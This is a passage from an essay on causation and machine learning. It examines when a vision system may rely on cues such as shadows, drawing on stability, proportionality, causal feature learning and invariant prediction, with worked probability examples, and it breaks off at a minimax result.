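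Neither the hex nor the building's shadow causes what it predicts. But the shadow's length correlates with the building's height wherever the sun is shining, for any building and any observer, while the hex correlates with solubility only because of how someone assembled the collection. The relevant difference seems to be how widely each correlation holds beyond the original observations.

### Stability

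This is a difference in stability, like the one between the barometer and the word "sushi". *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) applies the term to causal relationships. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo 2018) gives the example that pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster, unless the pedal has come loose from the engine. It defines a background circumstance as any state of affairs about which the cause and effect variables carry no explicit information. The variables here are whether the driver has pressed the pedal and whether the car has sped up. Neither specifies how the pedal is connected, so the connection belongs to the background.

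Stability comes in degrees, because almost every causal relationship fails under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the link between smoking and lung cancer, which holds across different diets, surroundings and populations. It adds that a relationship can also fail when the cause takes extreme values. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only until it breaks. The relationship between cars and the dark bands beneath them holds for every make and colour of car, but fails at night.

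However, neither a shadow nor a barometer's needle causes what it predicts. Applying Woodward's idea to them requires extending it to the probability of the target given the cue, and asking whether that probability stays the same as background conditions change.

### Sun and cloud

A small invented example shows what can happen. In half of all scenes there is an obstacle on the road, whatever the weather. In sunshine, a dark band appears with probability 0.9 if there is an obstacle and 0.1 if there isn't. Under cloud, a band appears with probability 0.1 either way, perhaps because of a damp patch. (Real shadows under cars survive overcast days, so the "cloud" here is more like night.)

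If there is no band, how likely is an obstacle? By Bayes' rule, the chance in sunshine is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

Under cloud, it is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

In sunshine, a missing band is therefore good evidence that the road is clear, but under cloud it is no evidence. We can compare three systems: one trained only in sunshine, one trained on equal amounts of sun and cloud but unable to tell them apart, and one trained on both that takes the weather into account.

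| Chance of an obstacle | No band, sun | No band, cloud | Band, sun | Band, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only in sun | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trained on both, blind to weather | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained on both, uses weather (correct) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The system trained in sunshine is badly overconfident under cloud, but counting its errors would not reveal this. If it and the correct system had to answer yes or no, both would be right half the time on cloudy days, because the band is then unrelated to whether there is an obstacle. In the nine cloudy scenes out of ten that have no band, the sun-trained system puts the chance of an obstacle at 10%, when half of those roads are actually blocked. A car relying on that estimate might reasonably keep its speed.

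The system that can't see the weather estimates 0.36, which is the correct average over the mixture it trained on but wrong in every individual scene. If four days in five are cloudy in winter, the true average rises to 0.45, and the estimate is then wrong on average too.

The third system succeeds because it uses the weather. The weather alone doesn't predict obstacles, since they are equally common in sun and cloud. Screening features one at a time and keeping only those that predict the target would therefore exclude it.

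### A proposal, and some cases to try it on

The example suggests that a system can legitimately rely on a cue if the cue's link to the target is stable across the conditions in which people will use the system, or if the system tracks the conditions on which the link depends.

The two halves match two kinds of stability that Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo distinguish. A generalization has more breadth if it holds in a wider range of circumstances. If a gene makes people take risks, "this gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only for people who can afford to bungee-jump and live near somewhere to do it. A generalization has more guidance if it states a condition it depends on. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" covers the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it also indicates that the other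 kind of cholesterol is largely harmless. Blanchard and colleagues were writing about explanations, but engineers face the same choice. They can look for a cue that works in all weather, perhaps the outline of the car, or keep the shadow and teach the system when to rely on it.

The proposal gives sensible answers in most of the cases so far. A barometer passes at a fixed weather station. A hiker who carries one up a mountain will see the needle fall even when no storm is coming, so she is wrong to rely on it unless she corrects for altitude. The word "sushi" fails once the model is used in another city without any input indicating the change.

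A real fridge standing on a sunlit road casts a shadow, so van Dijk and de Croon's edited picture of a fridge without one shows something a car would not encounter in that light. By this criterion, the experiment alone doesn't establish that the network was in error. The network would be in error if the car also had to drive where objects cast no visible shadow, which it presumably would.

Causation matters again when somebody interferes with the cue. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) mentions the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. The correlation might help someone predict births, but a politician could not raise the birth rate by importing storks. Similarly, in the sunny half of the invented example, seeing a band raises the chance of an obstacle from 0.5 to 0.9, while painting one leaves it at 0.5. A system that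 encounters a painted band will wrongly estimate the chance at 0.9, even if it has full information about the weather. If the system is used where pranksters paint black bands, the link between band and obstacle is not stable across its conditions of use. A cause's link to its effect, by contrast, survives at least some interventions on the cause. This is a good reason to prefer causes when people can profit from faking a cue, which is a much weaker demand than always using causes.

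The proposal doesn't cover harm, so the abuse filter that Bell and Wang describe could pass. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell whether the criterion is met. A team that has only filmed in sunshine has no data on what happens under cloud, and might not think to record the weather, since it never varied. To notice the danger, they would have to know something about light that is not in their footage.

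### Who chooses the conditions of use?

The obvious objection is that the difference between evidence and nuisance still depends on what people want, because someone may have to choose the "conditions of use." A car may legitimately rely on a cue in Arizona but not in Scotland, and the pictures don't show where the car will be driven.

Interventionists can reply that every claim about the size of an effect is relative to background circumstances in this way, which is why Woodward's definition includes *B*. When we say that pressing the pedal speeds up the car, we assume that the pedal is connected, but that doesn't make the claim a matter of opinion. Besides, the conditions of use are often facts about the future. For example, the designers can be wrong about whether the owner will drive at night.

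This reply deals with the charge of subjectivity, but it is hard to apply when designers have to compare two cues. Suppose one cue works in all weathers in a single city, and another works across a whole continent but only in sunshine. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is straightforward to say which is more stable only when one set of circumstances contains the other. Otherwise, they say, the comparison may be impossible without some measure of how many circumstances there are and how much each matters. One could weight circumstances by hours of driving, which is a matter of fact. But Blanchard and colleagues also give extra weight to circumstances that people regard as "salient" and "important", which is surely reasonable in driving. Children rarely run into the road at dusk, but few people would want a designer to neglect that case because it is rare.

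So people have to decide how much each condition counts, as well as which conditions to include.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

In machine learning, the distinction between the flagpole and its shadow corresponds to one between two kinds of prediction task. Schölkopf, Janzing and their co-authors call a task causal if the system predicts an effect from its cause, and anti-causal if it predicts a cause from its effect, as a shadow detector does. Their example of an anti-causal task is reading a handwritten 7, where a program uses the marks on the paper to infer the intention that produced them.

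The argument assumes that, in nature, the mechanism that turns a cause *C* into its effect *E*, *P*(*E* | *C*), carries no information about how often each value of the cause occurs, *P*(*C*). On this assumption, a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, the machinery that cells use to splice genetic messages may work in much the same way in different species, although the messages differ.

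If this is right, causal and anti-causal predictors are vulnerable to different changes. Someone who predicts the firmness of an egg from its boiling time can carry on as before when the kitchen starts boiling eggs for longer, since the inputs have changed but the mechanism hasn't. (Even then, a model fitted to three-minute eggs may be poor at ten minutes, because it had few such examples to learn from.) An anti-causal predictor has no such protection. Suppose the car from the invented example moves to a quiet road where only one scene in a hundred contains an obstacle. The sun works as it did before, so bands still appear with probability 0.9 and 0.1. But the chance of an obstacle given a band falls from 0.9 to

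(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

The inference from band to obstacle was unstable even though the causal relationship between them was perfectly stable. Anti-causal prediction therefore needs the right base rate as well as stability in Woodward's original sense. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning the mechanism first, here the 0.9 and the 0.1, and then applying Bayes' rule with whatever base rate holds in the new place. A system built that way would need only a new base rate for the quiet road.

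Cloud is a harder case because it changes the mechanism itself. Knowing that the obstacle causes the band isn't enough, since the mechanism and the base rate are assumed only to vary independently, not to stay constant. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to work out which of the two has changed, but these need further assumptions, such as that the noise is simply added to the effect. In the invented example, it is easier to include the weather as a further cause of the band. The probability of a band given both obstacle and weather is then the same on every day of the year.

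Schölkopf and colleagues also found some evidence that causal direction matters in semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. If the inputs cause the target, the distribution of the inputs should carry no information about how the target depends on them, so unlabelled inputs should be useless. If the target causes the inputs, unlabelled inputs might help. They tested this against other researchers' published results. Among 26 classification datasets, a method that used unlabelled data made no significant difference on the three they judged causal, but reduced errors on several of those they judged anti-causal or affected by a hidden common cause. In a separate collection of regression problems, where the target is a number, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets (*p* = 0.0156) and usually did little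 for the nine causal ones (*p* = 0.65).

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value the test can give, and a null result on nine does not prove there was no benefit. The researchers also sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and they call the analysis preliminary. It concerns learning from unlabelled data, so it does not show whether anti-causal features help or hurt in new domains.

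Sorting datasets by causal direction is difficult partly because the direction can depend on where the labels came from. In the handwriting example, the label is the digit the writer meant, which causes the image, so the task is anti-causal. If someone else reads the digits afterwards and labels them, the image causes the label, and the task is causal even though the images are the same. In driving footage, the shadow under a car is not a cause of the label if the label records whether a radar found something on the road, but it may well be one if the label records what an annotator saw. A network trained on the annotator's labels can predict them perfectly by making the same mistakes as the annotator.

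## Proportionality: how finely a relevant feature should be described

The shadow that van Dijk and de Croon pasted under a fridge can also be accurately described as a dark patch, or as a patch of one particular shade of grey. An intervention on any of these three features might have changed what the network detected, so the definition of causal relevance doesn't tell us which description to use. To choose among them, philosophers appeal to proportionality, the requirement that a description of a cause have neither too much nor too little detail for its effect.

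### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie who pecks at targets of any shade of red and at no others. She pecks at a scarlet target. Did she peck because it was scarlet, or because it was red?

Yablo's answer was that she pecked because it was red. Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, set out the definitions behind this answer. They concern a general property, such as red, and the more specific forms it can take, such as scarlet and crimson. For a property *C*, a more specific form *D*, and an effect *E*:

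- *C* screens off *D* from *E* if *E* would still have happened had *C* been present without *D*.
- *C* is enough for *E* if *C* screens off all of its more specific forms.
- *C* is required by *E* if no more general property screens *C* off.
- *C* is proportional to *E* if it is both enough for *E* and required by *E*.

If the target had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. Red also screens off every other shade of red, so it is enough for pecking. The more general property "brightly coloured" does not screen off red, because if the target had been brightly coloured but not red, it might have been green, and Sophie would not have pecked. If no other more general property screens off red either, red is required as well as enough, and is therefore proportional to the pecking.

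The same test applies to the fridge. If a black plank on the road would have had the same effect on the network as the shadow, then "dark patch" screens off "shadow", and it is misleading to say that the network relies on shadows.

Yablo went further and held that "the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck" is false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 with an example that Woodward recounts in *Proportionality*, a short summary of his own later view. Suppose *Y* depends on *X*, and *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22. Then *X* = 3 is more specific than it needs to be, since "3 or 22" would have been enough. But it seems wrong to conclude that *X* = 3 did not cause *Y* = 6, since a frost can kill a plant even if a heatwave would have killed it too.

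Woodward accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a merit in causal claims rather than a condition for their truth. In his 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face*, he says a causal claim can go wrong by being false or by leaving something out. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" is false because it implies that she would have pecked at a green target. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" is true, but it leaves out that she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Some true claims leave out less than others, and so are more proportional. "Scarlet or crimson" leaves out less than "scarlet" but more than "red".

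This makes proportionality a weaker requirement than it first appears. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. We can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or by giving its exact weight and adding the rule that this hook drops anything over 20 pounds. The second explanation leaves nothing out, so Woodward's standard gives no reason to prefer the first. Woodward agreed in his reply. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, Rubenstein describes Woodward's later view as permitting coarse descriptions but not requiring them.

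A network can therefore take in the exact brightness of every pixel without relying on too much detail, as long as its output doesn't change with differences that are irrelevant to the effect.

### Grouping images by their effects

Yablo's definitions assume that somebody has already picked out red and scarlet as candidates. A camera provides only pixels. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, proposed a way to construct the right feature from the pixels, now known as causal feature learning. It puts two images *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the same group exactly when

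*p*(*Y* | do(*x*₁)) = *p*(*Y* | do(*x*₂)) for every value of *Y*.

Here *Y* is some response to the image, such as what a person does on seeing it, and do(*x*) means replacing the image with *x* without changing anything else. The feature that causes the response is the group an image belongs to.

Their main example uses pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the response more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but a hidden factor both puts it in the picture and makes the response more likely, as with the barometer and the storm. To see how the grouping works, suppose that the response has a basic chance of 0.1, that a horizontal bar adds 0.4, and that the hidden factor, which is present half the time, adds 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

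| Picture | Chance of the response when someone finds this picture | Chance when someone puts this picture there |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The hidden factor must be present when someone finds a picture with a vertical bar. If someone puts the picture there instead, the factor is still present only half the time, so it adds 0.15 on average whatever the picture contains. Pictures therefore fall into four groups under observation but only two under intervention, those with a horizontal bar and those without.

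Each of the two causal groups is a union of observational groups. Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, in almost all models of this kind, the causal grouping merges some observational groups but never splits one. There are more than 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of ten pixels by ten, too many to test. If the theorem applies, testing one picture from each observational group is enough, which in this example means four experiments.

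"Almost all" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, as the single point 0.5 does on the line from 0 to 1. But an exception is easy to construct. Suppose the hidden factor adds 0.4 instead of 0.3, the same amount as the horizontal bar. The two pictures with one bar then have the same observed chance, 0.5, but their effects still differ, since putting the horizontal bar in the picture gives a chance of 0.7 and putting the vertical bar there gives 0.3. An experimenter who trusted the theorem would test only one of the two pictures and assign the result to both.

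An exact tie may be improbable, but a few hundred observations aren't enough to distinguish a tie from a near-tie. The theorem is therefore more useful for deciding which experiments to run first than for justifying skipping the others. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that results of this sort matter only if measure is a good guide to which probabilities we should expect to encounter.

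Chalupka and colleagues tested their method on pictures of bars, with random noise in about 3% of the pixels. A small neural network first learned the causal groups. A second procedure then altered pictures as little as possible to switch the response on or off, checked whether each alteration worked, and used the results to retrain the network. In the first round, almost 40% of the alterations failed. By the twentieth, only about 6% did, and the procedure had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar while ignoring the vertical one.

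A second experiment used people's readings of handwritten digits as the response. For example, the procedure might try to alter a 9 until people read it as a 0. In each round, 200 online workers judged 10,000 altered images, with five workers per image. The procedure failed less often over successive rounds, but its alterations became larger, because turning one digit into another means changing whole strokes.

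These experiments show that the method can work on simple images, though the researchers built the right answer into the first one. They say they were developing a theory, not an advanced vision system. The results are not evidence that the method would find the cause of a driver's reaction in a busy street.

### Determinate effects

Fang and Zhang noticed that Yablo's definitions and causal feature learning give nearly the same results. The instruction "Make the target red" is ambiguous, because the target could be scarlet or crimson. Fang and Zhang say that an intervention has a determinate effect if every way of carrying it out gives the effect the same probability. "Make the target red" has a determinate effect because Sophie pecks at every shade of red, but "Make the target something other than scarlet" does not, because she pecks at crimson and not at cyan.

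They show that when effects are probabilistic, being "enough for" an effect means having a determinate effect. The proportional cause is then the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects. A variable is too coarse if it groups together states with different effects, and too fine if the values of some coarser variable also all have determinate effects. When the candidates are all the ways of dividing up a given set of states, the proportional cause is exactly the grouping that causal feature learning constructs.

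According to Fang and Zhang, the coarsest variable is preferable because it supports the most informative claim. If the difference between red and non-red determines whether Sophie pecks, then the difference between scarlet and cyan does too, since scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of non-red. The reverse doesn't follow, because someone who knows only about scarlet and cyan can't tell what she would do with crimson.

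That is a good reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet" in a claim of the form "*X* causes *Y*", but it doesn't show that coarse descriptions are always more informative. A complete list of what Sophie does at each hue would convey everything the claim about red conveys, just as Hitchcock's rule about the hook supplies the information that the exact weight alone leaves out.

### Four images and two effects

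A hypothetical example shows how a shadow is treated under the grouping. Annotators answer two questions about each of four images, which cover every combination of having a car or not and having a shadow on the road or not.

| Image | Chance of the label "car" | Chance of the judgement "the car touches the ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Car with shadow | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Car without shadow | 0.98 | 0.40 |
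| Shadow without car | 0.02 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0 |

If the effect is the label "car", the images fall into two groups, those with a car and those without. A shadow doesn't affect which group an image belongs to, even if it predicts the label very well in ordinary footage. Suppose that 45% of the frames show a car with a shadow, 45% show neither, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. Suppose also that annotators label 88% of the frames with a shadow as "car", and only 12% of the rest. Adding or removing the shadow still makes no difference to the label they give.

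If the effect is the judgement that the car touches the ground, the proportional feature is a variable with three values: a car with a shadow, a car without one, and no car. The shadow matters because a car without one often seems to float, but it matters only when there is a car.

This suggests a test for whether a network relies on a nuisance. Suppose a network reports a car with probability 0.95 in the first image and 0.30 in the second. If its task is to reproduce the label "car", it should treat the two images alike, so the difference shows that it relies on something it ought to ignore. The network should distinguish the images if its task is instead to judge contact with the ground.

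However, the test only works when the target is a response to the image. Suppose the target is instead whether there is a real car on the road. Editing a picture doesn't change that, so all four images have the same effect on the target and fall into a single group. Taken literally, this would mean that no feature of the picture is relevant to finding cars, not even the visible car. Chalupka and colleagues rule out such cases at the start by assuming that the response comes after the image and doesn't cause anything in it. Finding obstacles is an anti-causal task, so their method doesn't apply to it.

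One could group images by the ordinary probability *p*(*Y* | *x*) instead, but this can change with the environment. In the earlier example of sun and cloud, scenes with and without a dark band would form two groups in sunshine but only one under cloud, where the band is no evidence of an obstacle. For anti-causal tasks, then, one still has to consider stability, because how finely to describe the system's cues depends on the conditions in which it will be used.

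### Scarlet or cyan?

The replies to Shapiro and Sober don't explain where the candidate descriptions come from. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this is a serious gap. She was responding to Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality, which she reads as requiring changes in the cause to match changes in the effect one to one. The variable "red or not red" meets this requirement, because one value goes with pecking and the other with not pecking. But a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also meets it. The requirement was introduced to give a reason to prefer red to scarlet, and it doesn't give one.

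An obvious repair is to require that the cause variable cover every way the effect could come about, but this rules out red as well as scarlet and cyan, because Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The best explanation of her pecking would then be that she was shown a red target, fed, tickled or electrically stimulated, and no scientist would explain it that way.

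Stability does not rule out this combined variable. Red targets, food and tickling each work only under their own background conditions, so the combined claim depends on all of those conditions and seems unstable. But one can write the conditions into the variable ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air, or…"), which makes the claim as stable as a claim can be. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on which variables count. That limit might come from metaphysics, as a distinction between natural and unnatural properties, or from human interests.

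Several people have given a good answer to the first half of her argument. Thomas Blanchard replied in 2020 that the variable with the values red and non-red is more informative than the one with scarlet and cyan. Woodward's later account supports this, because a claim about scarlet and cyan omits what happens with crimson and green. Fang and Zhang reach the same result from their definitions. Scarlet is a form of red and cyan a form of non-red, so the scarlet/cyan variable refines the red/non-red one. Since the coarser variable already has determinate effects, the finer one is not proportional.

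The second half is harder to answer. Woodward responds that food, tickling and red targets should be separate variables, because they work through different pathways and one can manipulate them independently. This fits scientific practice, but Rubenstein points out that it needs precise criteria for what counts as one pathway or one intervention. Other philosophers would trade off proportionality against cohesion, which is roughly how similar the cases under a description are to one another, but this requires a separate measure of similarity.

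A trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image. If the effect is the output "car", grouping images by their effect collects all the images that the network classifies as "car", which might include images of cars, posters of cars and black planks. This grouping is perfectly proportional as an account of what causes the output, but it is almost useless, because it amounts to saying that the network outputs "car" whenever it receives an image that makes it output "car". This is much like the explanation in a Molière joke that Franklin-Hall mentions, in which a doctor says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue".

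To learn something from the grouping, someone has to describe what its images have in common. One person might describe them as "things with shadows" and another as "things with a dark lower edge". They could then look for an image that fits only one of the descriptions and see which group it belongs to. Proportionality gives them a reason to run that experiment, but they have to think of the descriptions themselves.

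### Losing detail on purpose

Exact equality is a strict standard. Suppose annotators apply the label "car" with probability 0.98 when the car has a shadow and 0.97 when it doesn't. Causal feature learning would then keep the shadow as a relevant feature, and about four thousand labels for cars with a shadow and four thousand for cars without one would usually be enough to detect the difference. With enough data, almost any feature might show some tiny effect, and the grouping would be nearly as detailed as the images.

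In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that people sensibly throw away such details. Suppose smoking twenty Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking twenty cigarettes of another brand. Proportionality, as they understand it, favours a variable that distinguishes the brands. But someone who wants to avoid cancer needs to know only that they shouldn't smoke. Kinney and Lombrozo call throwing away such details "lossy compression", after the methods of shrinking a file that discard some of its information.

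They also describe a test for whether the lost detail matters, based on how much someone would pay to learn which intervention had taken place before deciding what to do. If a person would pay no more to learn the brand than to learn whether the patient smokes, the description can omit the brand. By this test, a driver about to brake for a large object in the road has no reason to pay extra to learn whether it is a fridge or a piano.

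In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward distinguishes several ways of losing detail. Sometimes the detail makes practically no difference. The pressure of a thin gas depends on its temperature and volume, and once those are fixed, the positions of the individual molecules hardly matter. This is due to the physics, not anybody's preferences. In other cases the detail matters a little, and people give it up for something else, such as a claim that applies more widely or is easier to remember.

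Woodward finds it plausible that people make such trade-offs. He thinks that if everyone made them in the same way, that would be striking and would need explaining, but if they vary from person to person, it is unclear what a general theory could add. He doubts that there is one correct standard, and describes proportionality as "at best only part of this story".

Woodward's original idea seems to explain why nobody has to mention the molecules, but not why an engineer may ignore a difference between 0.98 and 0.97. Explaining that requires knowing what would follow from ignoring the difference.

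### Grouping by what is at stake

Kinney and Watson include the consequences in the method. They start with two complaints about causal feature learning and illustrate both with an invented table of smoking habits and age at death.

| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
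| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The first complaint is the familiar one that the method separates the two brands because of trivial differences. The second is that it can group together effects that most people would regard as very different. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, a later paper on causal feature learning from 2015, extends the method to construct the effect variable as well as the cause. In Kinney and Watson's statement of the rule, two outcomes belong together if they are equally probable under every intervention. In the table, dying before 50 and dying after 90 are equally probable for each habit, so the method would treat them as the same outcome.

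Kinney and Watson's alternative requires a utility function, which gives a number for how good each combination of habit and age at death is for a particular person. They group two ages at death together only if the person values them equally whatever the habit. To group the habits, they calculate the expected utility of each one by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They then put the habits with the highest expected utility in one group and the rest in another.

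The utilities chosen for this example are those of someone who enjoys smoking but would also like to live. Not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro about 1,772, and smoking the other brand about 1,729. Neither brand is the best option, so they go into the same group, leaving only the distinction between smoking and not smoking.

This is the right answer, but the rule reaches it in a risky way. It groups the brands because both are second-best, not because they are similar, so it would also include an option with an expected utility of minus a million. A car that used such a grouping would distinguish only between the best manoeuvre and everything else, so it would treat clipping the kerb and hitting a pedestrian as equivalent. This would do no harm as long as the best manoeuvre was always available.

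Kinney and Watson's algorithm is less drastic than the definition because it clusters options by how close their expected utilities are. In a simulation with 10,000 samples, it correctly grouped two options each worth 2.25 and separated them from options worth 4.50 and 7.50.

They also reanalysed weather records that Chalupka and colleagues had used, consisting of 13,140 weekly maps of wind speeds and sea temperatures from the equatorial Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, one of them the westerly winds associated with El Niño, the periodic warming of that ocean. Kinney and Watson then imagined somebody who strongly preferred a sea temperature of 26°C. With that preference, their method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the same westerly winds, and treated the rest as similar. Since the data were the same, the difference came from the method and the preferences.

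The algorithm's output depends on people's interests, but it also contains information about the weather. Someone who prefers 26°C still needs data to find out which winds make that temperature less likely. Kinney and Watson answer the objection that the exercise is trivial because it only reflects people's interests by saying that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. That reply is inadequate, because a goal can lead someone to ask a question without affecting the answer.

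The utility function is a human prior, and it is demanding to specify because someone has to assign a value to every combination of cause and effect. Grouping by utility can distinguish a feature that leads to harmless errors from one that leads to deadly errors, which the stability criterion could not do. But this works only if the people who assign the values have taken the deaths into account.

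### What proportionality leaves open

Once the effect and the set of possible inputs are fixed, any two inputs either have the same effect or don't, so there is exactly one way to group the inputs by effect. Two researchers who disagree about the groups can, in principle, settle the matter by experiment. To that extent, how finely a feature should be described is an objective matter, though the researchers must still choose how large a difference to ignore.

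We have to choose the effect on other grounds, as we did when asking whether a shadow is a cause at all. Often more than one effect matters. Hitchcock points out that a picture's weight affects what it costs to post and whether one person can lift it, as well as whether it will fall off the wall. "More than 20 pounds" is the right description for explaining why the picture falls, but it is too coarse for working out the postage, so it makes sense to record the weight itself. Similarly, a driving system that detects cars and judges whether they are touching the ground has to ignore a car's shadow when detecting the car, but needs it when judging contact with the ground.

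The set of inputs matters just as much. With only two of the four images, a car with a shadow and an empty road, the grouping for the label "car" would have put each image in its own group. One could then have described the difference as "car" or as "shadow", and the grouping would not have favoured either. Rubenstein discusses a similar case, the sound a coin makes when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape, but since these go with its value, one could almost as well say that the sound depends on the value. To distinguish the two descriptions, one needs a coin of the same size and shape but a different value, and ordinary change may not include one.

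Adding inputs can also make a feature relevant again. The shadow was irrelevant to the label "car" because the annotators could see the cars clearly. If the set also included distant cars at dusk, annotators might label a grey smudge as a car more often when there was a dark band beneath it. The shadow would then be relevant to the label, but only for the smudges.

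## What data alone can and cannot settle: the mathematical results

Causal feature learning depends on experiments with images, but most systems learn from observational records, such as labelled driving footage. Whether these records show which features a system should use depends on what may change between training and use. If nothing will change, the data are enough, and they usually support using shadows.

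### When nothing changes

If a system will only meet cases from the distribution that produced its training data, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the target among all cases with the same features, *E*[*Y* | *X* = *x*] (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020, *A causal framework for distribution generalization*). The formula is the same whether a feature is a cause or an effect of the target. A feature can be left out without loss only if it adds no information once we know the others.

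The Markov boundary, a term from Judea Pearl, is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. If a causal graph includes every relevant variable, and no influences happen to cancel exactly, the Markov boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the earlier example of sun and cloud, the weather doesn't predict obstacles by itself, but it belongs to the Markov boundary because it is another cause of the dark band.

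Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that shows how much an effect can be worth. One could think of *X*₁ as a patient's exposure to a toxin, *Y* as the severity of the illness, and *X*₂ as a symptom score:

*X*₁ = noise with variance *v*

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance *v*

*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of *Y* from both features is

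*X*₁ / (*v* + 1) + *v* *X*₂ / (*v* + 1).

If *v* is 10, the symptom score gets ten times the weight of the exposure. Using both gives a mean squared error of about 0.9, compared with 10 for the best prediction from exposure alone. A doctor who ignored symptoms because they don't cause the disease would discard most of the evidence.

### Looking for what stays the same

If *v* rises from 10 to 20, the best weights change from 1/11 and 10/11 to 1/21 and 20/21, but the best prediction from *X*₁ alone is *X*₁ itself, whatever *v* is. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) recounts that the economist Trygve Haavelmo realised in 1943 that the relationship between a target and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system are disturbed. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) reverses this reasoning and uses invariance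 to look for causes.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests, for every subset of the features, whether the target's distribution given that subset is the same in every environment. It then reports the features that all the passing subsets share. If the tests work properly at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature it reports is a direct cause. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so Bühlmann recommends first discarding features that add no information about the target beyond what the others provide, which amounts to keeping the Markov boundary.

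The experimenter doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, as long as nothing acts directly on the target. In one of Peters and colleagues' examples, knocking out various genes made another gene's activity more variable, so the empty subset failed. But given the activity of one further gene, the distribution did not differ significantly from the one without knockouts, so that further gene counted as a possible cause.

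A variant of the toxin example shows what the method can miss. Suppose exposure leads to illness in the same way at every hospital, but the hospitals differ in other ways.

| What differs between hospitals | Subsets that pass | Features reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None |
| How accurately staff score symptoms | The empty subset; exposure | None |
| How much exposure varies | Exposure; exposure with symptoms | Exposure |
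| Both | Exposure | Exposure |

If only the scoring differs, illness is equally common everywhere, so predicting from no features is also stable and the method reports nothing. If only the exposure differs, exposure and symptoms both pass, because the link between symptoms and illness never changes. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* gives similar simulated cases, in which two environments leave two candidate sets of features and a third environment eliminates one.

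Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that environments must differ in two separate ways: one that makes every subset containing an effect of the target fail the invariance test, and one that makes every subset omitting a direct cause fail it. The subsets that pass are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. There may be many of these, since one can add any feature that isn't an effect, but the set of direct causes alone is the unique smallest one.

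These results assume unlimited data. In Patel's simulations, two natural tests for invariance wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The test Patel settled on did better but still rejected them too often.

### The case for using only causes

Suppose someone can change the features in any way but cannot change how the target arises from its causes. Then no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the best predictor that uses only the target's direct causes. This is the minimax theorem, named for the minimum of the maximum error.

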